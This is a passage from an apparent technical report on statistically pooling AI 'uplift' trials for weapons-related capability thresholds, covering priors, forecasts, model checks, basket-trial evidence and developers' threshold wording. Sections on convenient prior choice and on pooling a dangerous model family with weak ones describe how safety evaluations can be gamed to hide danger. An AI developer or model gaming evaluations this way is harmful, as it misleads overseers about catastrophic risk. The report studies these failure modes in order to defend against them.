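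τ also limits how much we can learn from past trials about the effect in the next one. On the log odds scale, if about half the participants succeed, even an unlimited number of past trials of unlimited size can provide no more information about that effect than (4/τ)² participants in the new trial. For τ = 0.5, that is 64 people. If only 10% succeed, each participant provides less information and the limit rises to about 180. An analyst who thinks that past trials should count for more than this believes that τ is smaller.

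The half-Cauchy prior also peaks at zero but has a much longer tail. With a scale of 0.5, it gives a 6% probability to values of τ above 5. At τ = 5, true odds ratios would range over a factor of 18,000 either side of the average. Gelman recommends the half-Cauchy when there are few groups and the analyst wants only a loose constraint. He tested it on three of the eight schools in the coaching example, where a uniform prior allowed impossibly large values of τ and a half-Cauchy prior removed most of them. In *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, Polson and Scott also prefer it to the inverse-gamma as a default. On the log odds scale, however, we already know that very large values are implausible, so the half-normal prior's shorter tail is an advantage.

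For years the standard choice was an inverse-gamma prior on τ² with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001, because it simplified the computation and seemed uninformative. Gelman showed that it is informative. The data can never rule out τ = 0, so the likelihood stays high near zero, where the shape of this prior depends most on the arbitrary number chosen. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) is more favourable to the inverse-gamma. In its simulations, half-t priors, which include the half-Cauchy, generally had less bias, but inverse-gamma priors gave similar coverage with shorter intervals. The objection is therefore mainly to using an inverse-gamma prior without checking what its settings imply, and less to its shape.

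The next table applies seven priors to the four trials, with a flat prior for μ.

| Prior for τ | Posterior median of τ | Average odds ratio (95% interval) | New-setting odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.9 to 2.8 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.9 to 3.3 | 0.6 to 4.9 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.36 | 0.8 to 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.8 |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.8 to 3.4 | 0.5 to 5.6 |
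| Medical (log-normal) | 0.22 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 0.17 | 0.9 to 3.3 | 0.6 to 5.2 |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 0.82 | 0.6 to 5.7 | 0.2 to 18 |

The average odds ratio is between 1.6 and 1.8 in every row, but the upper limit for a new setting ranges from 3.2 to 18, which could easily change a decision about safeguards. Analysts have used both of the inverse-gamma priors as uninformative, yet the two give medians for τ that differ by a factor of five. Switching from half-normal to half-Cauchy at the same scale matters much less than doubling the scale, so the choice of scale deserves more attention.

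### Does variation in medicine transfer to AI trials?

Medicine has enough meta-analyses to show how large τ usually is. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014) analysed 14,886 of them, containing 77,237 studies, in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*. For a general healthcare question, they propose a log-normal prior for τ² with mean −2.56 and standard deviation 1.74 on the log scale. Under this prior, the median τ is 0.28, and 5% of values are above 1.16. This is the medical prior in the table above.

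They also give priors for 80 combinations of outcome and treatment. In comparisons of a drug with a placebo, the median τ is about 0.14 for deaths and 0.41 for biological markers divided into high and low. Researchers measure such markers in different ways and sometimes choose the cut-off after seeing the data. Expert scores for written plans have the same weaknesses, so an analyst who borrows priors from medicine should use those for subjective outcomes.

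In one example, four studies compare rates of major bleeding between anti-clotting treatments given after a heart procedure. The odds ratio is 0.54 (0.23 to 0.92) with the prior for that type of outcome, 0.49 (0.16 to 0.94) with the general prior, and 0.36 (0.03 to 2.18) with a uniform prior for τ between 0 and 5. Both informed priors therefore indicate a difference in bleeding, while the result with the uniform prior is inconclusive because its interval includes 1.

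*Two new methods to fit models for network meta-analysis* extends these priors to networks of treatments, on the grounds that there is no reason to expect trials to vary more because they belong to a network. That argument is weaker for uplift trials. They are likely to vary more than drug trials because the AI, the task and the definition of a novice all change from trial to trial, while a drug stays the same.

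Psychology may be a closer match, because its studies also measure what people do. Röver and colleagues cite 189 estimates of τ for standardised mean differences from the journal *Psychological Bulletin*, with a median of 0.20 and 5% above 0.66. Multiplying by 1.81 converts these to 0.36 and 1.2 on the log odds scale, slightly above the general medical values. *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses* reports a similar figure for continuous medical outcomes. Its median τ² is 0.03, which converts to a τ of about 0.31 on the log odds scale, although the range is very wide.

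The public uplift trials provide one rough check. The odds ratio in the computer-based study was about three times that in the laboratory trial. If τ were 0.28, fewer than 1% of pairs of studies would have true odds ratios that far apart, compared with 12% if τ were 0.5 and 44% if it were 1. Medical priors are therefore too narrow for a pool that mixes the two types of task. There are too few uplift trials to tell whether they are also too narrow for a pool of one type. The half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 is a sensible compromise, because it is close to the medical prior but puts more weight on values of τ between 0.3 and 1.

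### Family, tool and interaction variances

The joint model adds up five varying terms, so priors that each look modest can together allow too much variation. If all five standard deviations have half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5, the total standard deviation is about 0.5 × √5 = 1.1, and the odds ratio for a new combination could be nine times the average or a ninth of it. With a scale of 1, the factor is about 80. With the defaults in the first table, it is 5.

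The interaction prior needs a separate check. With a scale of 0.3 per term, the four-term interaction between two models and two tools has a standard deviation of about 0.6. The value of 1.2 from the tissue-simulation experiment with AI agents would be unusual under this prior but not implausible.

Gelman suggests giving all the standard deviations a common half-Cauchy prior and estimating its scale from the data, so that each estimate draws on the others. In a crop-style experiment with nine sources of variation, this gave much lower upper limits for the standard deviations than separate uniform priors did. A pool of uplift trials has fewer sources of variation, some with only two or three levels, so the data would barely inform the common scale. Fixing the scale in advance is simpler, and the analyst can halve and double it to see how the results change.

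*Modelling heterogeneity variances in multiple treatment comparison meta-analysis* recommends the medical priors for cases where each comparison has its own between-trial variance. These priors are unsuitable for the family and tool terms because the medical database shows how much trials of the same treatment differ, not how much Claude differs from Gemini.

### Benchmarks and earlier models as evidence

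An analyst may have information about the effect that the default prior leaves out, most obviously benchmark scores. These scores have misled people before, so they should enter the joint model as a predictor with an uncertain slope, not as the centre of a prior. In the METR post, Righetti recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but the trial found no significant uplift on its main outcome.

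Trials of earlier models are better evidence, and the new-setting effect from those trials can serve directly as the prior for the next trial. But if the new model is unlike its predecessors, a confident prior would pull a correct result towards an outdated one. Schmidli and colleagues addressed this in 2014 with a robust mixture, which combines the prior from past trials with a wide prior.

Suppose earlier trials give a prior for the log odds ratio with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The analyst puts 80% of the weight on this prior and 20% on a wider one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new trial then finds a log odds ratio of 2.5 (an odds ratio of 12) with a standard error of 0.4. That result is over five times as probable under the wider prior, so the wider prior's weight rises from 20% to 57%. The estimated odds ratio is 7.1, compared with 5.6 if the analyst had combined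 the new result with only the prior from earlier trials. If the new trial had found a log odds ratio of 0.6, the wider prior's weight would have fallen to 11% and the analyst would have kept almost all the benefit of the earlier data.

An analyst who builds a prior from earlier trials must leave those trials out of the pool, because otherwise they count twice.

### How well experts have forecast uplift

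When no relevant trials exist, analysts can base priors on expert forecasts. Two large trials have compared forecasts with results, and in both the forecasters overestimated the uplift from AI.

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the Active Site results were known. The odds ratios below come from each group's median forecasts of completing the core tasks.

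| Group | Without AI | With AI | Implied odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.2 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.78 |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates but closest to the actual odds ratio, which is what the average-effect prior describes. There were only 17 virologists, so this could be luck, but it does show that forecasts of success rates and forecasts of uplift need separate scoring. The trial's 95% interval for the odds ratio (0.20 to 3.0) includes all three forecasts, so the trial is much stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted uplift.

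After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI arm would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. That narrow range shows that the forecasters agreed, but an analyst should not use it as the width of a prior. In an arm of 77 people, a 7% success rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points from chance alone.

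The second comparison is a software trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran at METR and reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each task.

| Source | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
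| Developers' forecasts before each task | −24% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured result | +19% |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | −20% |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were wrong specifically about AI, and were still wrong after doing the work. The experts had only a weak financial incentive to forecast accurately. The maximum payment was $50 for most of them, and a forecast that was off by 0.5 still earned three quarters of the maximum.

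Later data are more favourable to AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI changed task time by −18% (95% interval −38% to +9%) for ten developers from the first trial, and by −4% (−15% to +9%) for 47 new ones. METR considers these figures very weak evidence and thinks they probably underestimate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and some people declined to take part. The first forecasts may have been roughly right for the tools of a year later, but that is little help to an analyst who needs a prior for a particular model.

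Self-reports are a risky basis for a prior. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown, and by 2 in March 2026. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

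Two cases justify discounting forecasts, though they are too few to establish how large the usual error is. One option is to centre the prior halfway between no effect and the forecast on the log scale, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. A forecast odds ratio of 2.7 then gives a prior centred on 1.6, with a 95% range from 0.3 to 8.

### Priors from language models

Asking a language model for a prior is cheaper than surveying experts, and its forecasts may be as good. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Active Site survey, announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

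Forecasting events is also a different skill from stating a prior with the right width. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested the second skill by asking one Anthropic model and one smaller Google model for the coefficients of regressions with little data. Centring the prior on the model's answer clearly helped in six of 18 external problems and hurt in four.

The models made nearly the same errors, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across repeated answers, rephrased questions and the two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 answers carry as much information as 1.05 independent ones, so an analyst who treated them as 20 independent experts would make the prior's standard deviation more than four times too small. The models' uncertainty intervals were also unreliable, containing the true value anywhere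 from 10% to 100% of the time.

When Zou and Liu replaced the variable names with neutral labels, the Anthropic model answered with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 every time, which shows that its useful answers depended on recognising the subject. This is a problem for uplift because a model that has read about the Active Site trial can repeat the result as if it were a forecast, and the analyst would then count the trial twice.

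A robust mixture limits the damage from a bad prior. In the audit, a mixture weighted by how well each part fitted the data never did more than 7.5% worse than the best available method on the external problems. A handful of uplift trials can't shift the weights far, so a language model's answer should start with a small weight, perhaps 20%.

### Could a developer pick a convenient prior?

A developer that wants to show its model is safe could lower the upper limit of the interval by choosing a prior centred on no effect, or a small scale for τ. In the sensitivity table, reducing the half-normal scale for τ from 1 to 0.2 cuts the upper limit for a new setting from 7.8 to 3.2.

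A developer who avoided Bayesian methods would still have this freedom. They could assume that all four trials share one true effect, which is a standard method that requires no prior. The interval for the average odds ratio would then be 0.9 to 2.6, narrower than with any prior in the sensitivity table. This method in effect gives τ = 0 a probability of 100%, but readers are less likely to notice that assumption than one stated as an explicit prior.

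The best protection against a convenient choice of priors is to register them before anyone sees the results. The registration should give the exact distributions, the code and the alternative priors the analyst will also report. Röver and colleagues hope that published guidance will help analysts avoid "(suspicion of) post-hoc tweaking". Turner and colleagues want "off-the-shelf" priors to be publicly available in advance to make Bayesian meta-analysis easier for reviewers. Published priors also leave analysts less room to choose convenient ones. Gelman's advice seems to conflict with registration, because he regards such priors as provisional and would change one that led to a senseless posterior. An analyst can register priors and still follow his advice by reporting the registered analysis first, then the revised one with the reason for the change.

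Reporting a sceptical and an alarmed prior side by side lets readers see how far the data settle the matter. For the four trials with τ = 0.5, the results are:

| Prior for the average effect | Prior odds ratio (95% range) | Posterior odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.1) |
| Default | 1.0 (0.14 to 7.1) | 1.6 (0.8 to 3.2) |
| Alarmed | 3.0 (1.1 to 8.0) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.8) |

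After four small trials, an analyst who started out sceptical can still doubt that AI helps at all, while one who started out alarmed would be almost certain that it does. With 40 trials of similar size and the same average result, their estimates of the odds ratio would be closer, at 1.6 for the sceptic and 1.8 for the alarmed analyst.

An outside body, such as a government AI institute, could go further and set the priors itself. It could publish a default, a sceptical and an alarmed prior, and require every developer to use all three. No company could then tailor a prior to its own model, and differences between companies' results would come from their data. The institute would need to set rules for τ as well as for the average effect, and update both on a fixed schedule as trials accumulate. Its priors could still be wrong, but the same error would apply to every developer.

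## Checking the fit and measuring how often pooling misleads

Even with good data and sensible priors, a pooled estimate can be wrong because the software computed it badly or because the model doesn't suit the trials. Checks on the fitted model can reveal both problems, but they can't measure how often the whole procedure would miss a dangerous AI system. To estimate that, the analyst has to run the procedure many times on simulated data with known true effects.

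### Checks on a single fit

The order of these checks matters, because the later ones mean nothing if the software has not explored the posterior properly.

#### Convergence

Stan normally runs four chains from different starting points. The R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and should be very close to 1. A common rule is to reject any fit in which R-hat exceeds 1.01 for any quantity. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the actual, correlated ones. An exceedance probability of 28% has a simulation error of about 2 percentage points with 400 effective draws, and about 0.7 points with 4,000.

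Stan also warns of divergent transitions, which mean the sampler could not follow the shape of the posterior. In a pooling model this usually happens when τ is close to zero. One chain may get stuck there, or all the chains may avoid the area. If they all avoid it, the estimate of τ is too high and the trial estimates shrink too little. Setting `adapt_delta` to 0.99 makes the sampler take smaller steps and often solves the problem. For the normal version of the model, the analyst can also compare the results with those from bayesmeta.

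#### Simulated data against real data

The analyst next uses the fitted model to simulate sets of trials with the same arm sizes as the real ones. The analyst then compares the simulated and real sets on features that matter for the conclusion, such as the number of arms with no successes, the largest odds ratio and the spread of results. The brms function `pp_check` plots many of these comparisons.

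Suppose five of twelve real control arms had no successes, but only 1% of the artificial sets have that many. The model then overstates how often controls succeed, and any risk ratio calculated from its baselines will be too close to 1. Each artificial trial should have a new effect drawn from Normal(μ, τ²). Reusing the fitted effects makes the check too easy to pass, because those effects were estimated from the real results.

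#### Leaving out each study

Refitting the model without each study in turn shows whether the conclusion depends on any one of them. For the four trials pooled by hand earlier, with τ = 0.5, the average odds ratio is 1.7, with an interval of 0.8 to 3.6. It rises to 2.1 without the second trial and falls to 1.5 without the first or third, which are small changes compared with the interval. If leaving out one study would reverse a decision about safeguards, the model fails this check, and the report should name that study.

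The analyst should also leave out a whole study and check whether the remaining studies predict its result. This is a harder test than the cross-validation in the Active Site analysis, which left out only single results.

#### Prior against posterior

If a quantity has nearly the same distribution before and after the analysis, the data said little about it. Three quantities from earlier examples show the range:

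| Quantity | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in the four trials, with τ = 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.00 | Standard deviation 0.35 |
| τ in the same four trials | Median 0.34 | Median 0.26 |
| Interaction between family B and the agent | Standard deviation 0.30 | Standard deviation 0.28 |

The trials provide most of the information about the average effect, but the estimate of the interaction comes almost entirely from the prior, so it is an assumption rather than a finding.

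### A dangerous family that pooling hides

A hierarchical model can pass all these checks and still give a dangerously wrong answer. Suppose researchers test four AI model families. Three have no effect, and one triples the odds of success (a log odds ratio of 1.1). Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. To exclude chance, assume the observed values equal the true ones.

Taken alone, the dangerous family's result gives a probability of 79% that its odds ratio exceeds 2, since 1.1 is 0.81 standard errors above ln 2 = 0.69. Now pool the four families with τ fixed at 0.3 and no prior information about μ. The average is 1.1/4 = 0.275, and the shrinkage weight is

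λ = 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.74

The dangerous family's estimate becomes

0.74 × 0.275 + 0.26 × 1.1 = 0.49

and its standard deviation, including the uncertainty in μ, is 0.33. The odds ratio falls from 3.0 to 1.6, and the probability that it exceeds 2 falls from 79% to 28%. Each harmless family's odds ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.2.

The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is false. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 0.3% of families have an effect of 1.1 or more, so luck would explain the high result much better than real danger would. But the four true effects have a standard deviation of 0.55, and most of that spread comes from the one family that the analyst most needs to find.

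| τ | Dangerous family's odds ratio | Probability that it exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 49% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 70% |
| No pooling | 3.0 | 79% |

Estimating τ from the data hardly helps. The classical method described earlier gives a τ of 0.23, even lower than 0.3. The default half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 gives a probability of 29%, and doubling the scale raises it only to 39%.

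The other checks don't reveal a problem either. If we leave out the dangerous family, the 95% interval for its predicted result runs from −1.3 to 1.3, which includes 1.1. In artificial data from the model, the highest of the four families is at least this far above the average about 20% of the time. Leaving out the family lowers the average odds ratio from 1.3 to 1.0, but a change of that size is not unusual with four noisy results.

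With nine harmless families instead of three, and τ still at 0.3, the probability that the dangerous family's odds ratio exceeds 2 drops to 13%. A developer could therefore make a worrying model look safer by pooling it with many weak ones.

More data on the suspect family helps more than any adjustment to the statistics. If a second trial of the same size also gave a log odds ratio of 1.1, the pooled probability would rise from 28% to 48%, compared with 87% from that family's two trials alone. Adding known differences between families, such as release date, to the model also helps. The opt-out mixture described earlier gives little protection with trials this small.

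### Simulating the whole procedure

One example shows that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. Before using a procedure on real trials, the analyst should simulate it from start to finish:

1. Choose a true effect for every family, along with baseline success rates and differences between studies.
2. Generate the number of successes in every arm, using realistic arm sizes.
3. Fit the model with the registered priors.
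4. Apply the registered decision rule to every family.
5. Repeat thousands of times, counting how often the rule flags a harmless family (a false alarm) and how often it fails to flag a dangerous one (a missed danger).
6. Do it all again for other true states of the world.

An estimated false-alarm rate of 10% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point with 1,000 simulation repeats and 0.4 points with 5,000. If the analyst plans to drop studies that fail a check, or to switch models when the fit is poor, the simulation has to include those steps. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested an automatic tool for small AI evaluations this way, because statistical methods that work separately can fail when combined.

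Because τ is fixed, a formula gives the exact error rates for the four families above. Suppose we flag a family if the probability that its odds ratio exceeds 2 is above 50%. Assume that a harmless family has no effect and a dangerous one has a log odds ratio of 1.1.

| True state | Chance of flagging | Separate analysis | Pooled, flag above 50% | Pooled, flag above 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmless | Each harmless family | 8% | 0.6% | 8% |
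| One dangerous | The dangerous family | 79% | 23% | 66% |
| One dangerous | Each harmless family | 8% | 4% | 26% |
| Three dangerous | Each dangerous family | 79% | 77% | 97% |
| Three dangerous | The harmless family | 8% | 38% | 79% |
| All dangerous | Each dangerous family | 79% | 93% | Over 99% |

Pooling works best when all the families are alike. If all are harmless, it cuts the false alarm rate from 8% to under 1%, and if all are dangerous, it raises the detection rate from 79% to 93%. But it misses a single dangerous family among harmless ones more than 75% of the time, and it raises a false alarm for a single harmless family among dangerous ones 38% of the time.

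The last column uses a lower cut-off, chosen to give the same false-alarm rate as separate analysis when every family is harmless. It recovers most of the lost detections but produces many more false alarms in mixed groups. No cut-off removes the problem, because the pooled estimate for each family depends partly on the others.

With the 50% cut-off, pooling lowers the detection rate by 56 percentage points when only one family is dangerous and raises it by 14 when all four are. If these were the only two cases, pooling would catch more dangerous families only if a dangerous family were more than four times as likely to be one of four as to be the only one. Whether a higher detection rate justifies the false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

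The choice of true states to simulate therefore matters as much as the number of repeats. Asano, Sato and Hirakawa (2023) point out in *Practical basket design for binary outcomes with control of family-wise error rate* that the error rates of most pooled designs are calibrated only in the scenarios selected for simulation. An uplift simulation should always include a state in which only one family is dangerous and at least one in which every trial has the same bias.

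### The evidence from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have argued about this problem for more than a decade. A basket trial tests one drug in several types of cancer that share a genetic feature, and each type may have only 20 or 30 patients. A false positive, concluding that a useless drug works in some type of cancer, corresponds to a false alarm about a harmless AI, and power corresponds to the chance of detecting a dangerous one.

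Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013) argued for pooling in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*. They simulated trials with four groups of patients and compared a hierarchical model with separate designs that had error rates of about 10%, and therefore about 90% power. When the drug worked in every group, the hierarchical model raised the power to at least 98%. When the drug worked in no group, trials using the model stopped earlier and needed four to seven fewer patients per group. But when the drug worked in only one group, the power for that group fell to 65%.

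In *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, Freidlin and Korn (2013) concluded from simulations that the hierarchical approach did not work well in trials of this kind, because the outcomes contained too little information to show whether the groups were similar enough to pool. Freidlin and Korn saw a use for simple pooling only when there were strong scientific grounds to expect the treatment to be equally active in every group.

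Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, confirmed the problem and proposed a remedy. They based their simulations on a real trial with four types of cancer and up to 30 patients per type. They considered the drug ineffective if the response rate was 20% or less, and set a target of 35%. They set every method's cut-off to give 10% false positives when all four rates were 20%, and ran 5,000 simulated trials for each scenario.

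| True response rates | Chance of declaring the drug effective | Separate | Hierarchical | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four at 35% | In each group | 72% | 97% | 81% |
| Three at 45%, one at 20% | In the 20% group (false positive) | 10% | 55% | 12% |
| Three at 20%, one at 35% | In the 35% group | 72% | 57% | 69% |
| Three at 15%, one at 35% | In the 35% group | 72% | 41% | 67% |

The last row most closely matches the hidden dangerous family. More patients per group would not have solved the problem, because the number of groups determines how well we can estimate the variation between them. The posterior for that variation was almost identical whether the drug worked in all four groups or in only two.

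Part of the failure, though not most of it, came from the prior. The hierarchical model in the table used an inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters, the kind that Gelman criticised. Switching to a half-normal prior on the variance raised the power in the last row from 41% to 53% and lowered the false-positive rate in the second row from 55% to 49%.

Chu and Yuan's calibrated method doesn't estimate the between-group variance in the usual way. It calculates a statistic T that measures how much the groups' response rates differ, and sets the variance to

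exp(a + b × ln T)

Before the trial, the researchers simulate similar and dissimilar groups and choose a and b so that similar groups share a lot of information and dissimilar ones share almost none. This removes most of the excess errors in the table, but loses about two thirds of the gain in power when the drug works everywhere. It is also less reliable when differences are moderate: with three groups at 30% and one at 20%, it gave 20% false positives, compared with 52% for the hierarchical model.

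Zhou and Ji (2024) defend pooling in *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials*. They argue that choosing a prior that shares information means believing the groups are probably alike, so performance when the groups are alike should count for more. In their simulations with moderate pooling, a posterior probability threshold of 0.946 kept the chance of any false positive at 5% when the drug worked nowhere. Keeping that chance below 5% in all six of their scenarios required a threshold of 0.996. Separate analysis needed 0.982 in both cases. At the higher threshold, pooling usually had less power than separate analysis when the drug worked in only some groups.

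Drugs tested in patients who share a mutation have worked across cancer types in some trials but not in others. Zhou and Ji describe a trial of larotrectinib that combined 55 patients with 12 types of cancer. About 75% responded, and the drug was approved for use across cancer types. In a trial of vemurafenib, 84 patients also shared a mutation, but the drug showed signs of activity in only some of their cancers. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) cites a study of another drug combination in which response rates differed greatly between tumour types with the same marker. A plausible reason to expect similar effects therefore does not guarantee them.

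*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) is the most recent large comparison. Sauer and colleagues published their plan in advance and tested a different pooling method in seven settings, with 3 to 20 groups. Under one of the method's two default configurations, six of the seven settings had at least one scenario in which the chance of a false positive somewhere in the trial was more than three times the nominal level. When there were many groups and many patients, the best configurations did no pooling at all. They also show by counterexample that, in general, no test has the highest power in every possible state of the world. Where a trial must strictly control false positives in each group, they recommend not pooling.

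These percentages don't carry over directly to uplift trials. Basket trials usually have no control arm and test one drug on different patients, while a pool of uplift trials compares different AI systems. Leading AI systems also tend to improve around the same time, which may make them more alike than tumours are. But the reason for the failures still applies, because a pool of uplift trials will also contain only a few families. An analyst can reasonably rely on pooling for the average effect, but should never use the pooled estimate alone to clear a particular family.

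### What to demand from a published estimate

Drug regulators already ask for much of the necessary information. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), accepts that researchers might pool information across related diseases. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials* (2026), the agency asks in the draft for trial protocols that justify the prior and any borrowed information, and specify the likelihood, success criteria and error rates. But Sauer and colleagues cite a 2026 review that found only 12 trials with this kind of adaptive pooling between arms, and in many of the trials it covered, the researchers did not explain how they had chosen the amount of pooling.

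A reader of a pooled uplift estimate should expect at least the following:

- the success counts or scores for every arm, and each family's separate estimate beside its pooled one
- the full model and priors, with the date of registration and the code
- the posterior for τ, and the main results under a prior that allows twice as much variation
- the largest R-hat, the smallest effective sample size and the number of divergent transitions
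- the main results with each study left out
- the false-alarm and missed-danger rates of the decision rule, including when only one family is dangerous

A developer can publish all of this without revealing what any participant wrote or did. If the separate and pooled estimates for a family fall on opposite sides of a danger threshold, the developer should say so in the report's summary and test that family again before relying on the lower figure.

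## Using a pooled estimate to decide whether a threshold is crossed

A pooled analysis gives a probability distribution over effect sizes, but a developer has to decide whether to adopt stricter safeguards. Someone therefore has to turn the developer's written threshold into a number and set how probable it must be that the effect exceeds that number before the developer acts.

### The wording of the thresholds

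The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the upper one if it can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

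Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For biology and chemistry, High means "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, according to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so this wording may change.

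Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold from the September 2025 version of its framework. The threshold is uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in additional expected harm at severe scale.

| | Anthropic, lower threshold | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Basic relevant technical background | Low to medium resources |
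| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and use it | Create a known threat | "Reference scenarios" |
| Baseline | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | Not stated |
| Size of effect | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful" assistance | Enough for "severe scale" harm |

None of the three companies gives a number. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, called it hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower threshold. The company also conceded that, if its upper threshold was taken literally, many models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons. It rewrote the upper threshold a month later, saying the revision was meant to track the threat of concern more closely (Anthropic, 2026).

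The new upper threshold describes the people and the baseline much better. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and the baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. But Anthropic still says it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. When the company judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold, thezvi agreed with the decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what higher score would have changed it.

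### Adding a population, a task, a baseline and a number

A pooled estimate can be compared with a threshold only if the threshold is as specific as the estimand. For example, a developer could commit to stricter safeguards if AI at least doubles the odds that science undergraduates complete a registered set of laboratory tasks in eight weeks, relative to using the internet without AI.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the baseline alone. Suppose a new model has an odds ratio of 2.4 compared with the tools of 2021, which are OpenAI's baseline, and the chatbots of 2023 had an odds ratio of 1.3 compared with the same tools. The new model's odds ratio compared with those chatbots is then 2.4/1.3, or about 1.8. It crosses a threshold of 2 on OpenAI's baseline but not on the 2023 one. Most trials use a third baseline, the internet of the year in which they took place.

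In principle, the threshold should come from the harm that society is willing to tolerate. Anterola and colleagues write expected annual harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. Suppose this comes to 10 casualties a year without AI. If AI multiplies the chance of success by R and changes nothing else, it adds 10 × (R − 1) casualties a year. A society that would accept five more should set the threshold at a risk ratio of 1.5. If the starting figure were one casualty a year, the same tolerance would put the threshold at 6.

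For biological attacks there is too little history to estimate any of the three factors, and Anterola and colleagues give no values for the number of attempts or the harm. Any numerical threshold is therefore partly a convention. An odds ratio of 2 is a natural example because Anthropic used a doubling in its virology protocol trials.

### How existing and proposed rules work

#### Amazon's significance rule

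Gupta and colleagues call uplift material if, on at least one of the experts' scores, the difference between the plans is at least 10% of the score's range and is significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Both conditions must hold for generative uplift, when people write plans with AI from the start, and for revisionist uplift, when they use AI to improve existing plans.

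The size condition is useful because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a very large study. But the rule misses many effects that are large enough to count as material. Suppose AI raises an 11-point score by exactly one point, the standard deviation is two points, and 45 plans with AI are compared with 92 without. If the correction covers 30 comparisons, the chance of a significant result on that score is only about 35%. If the revisionist comparison has the same chance and is independent of the first, both will be significant about 12% of the time.

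Requiring both kinds of uplift is also hard to justify given the threat. In at least one domain, Gupta and colleagues found significant generative and revisionist effects in opposite directions. Someone who starts a plan with AI gets the generative benefit even if AI makes other people's finished plans worse.

After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and its content filters, and the retest results no longer met the criteria. A retest with fewer people could also fail to meet the criteria just because it has less statistical power, so retest results should be reported with an uncertainty interval.

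#### Anthropic's doubling

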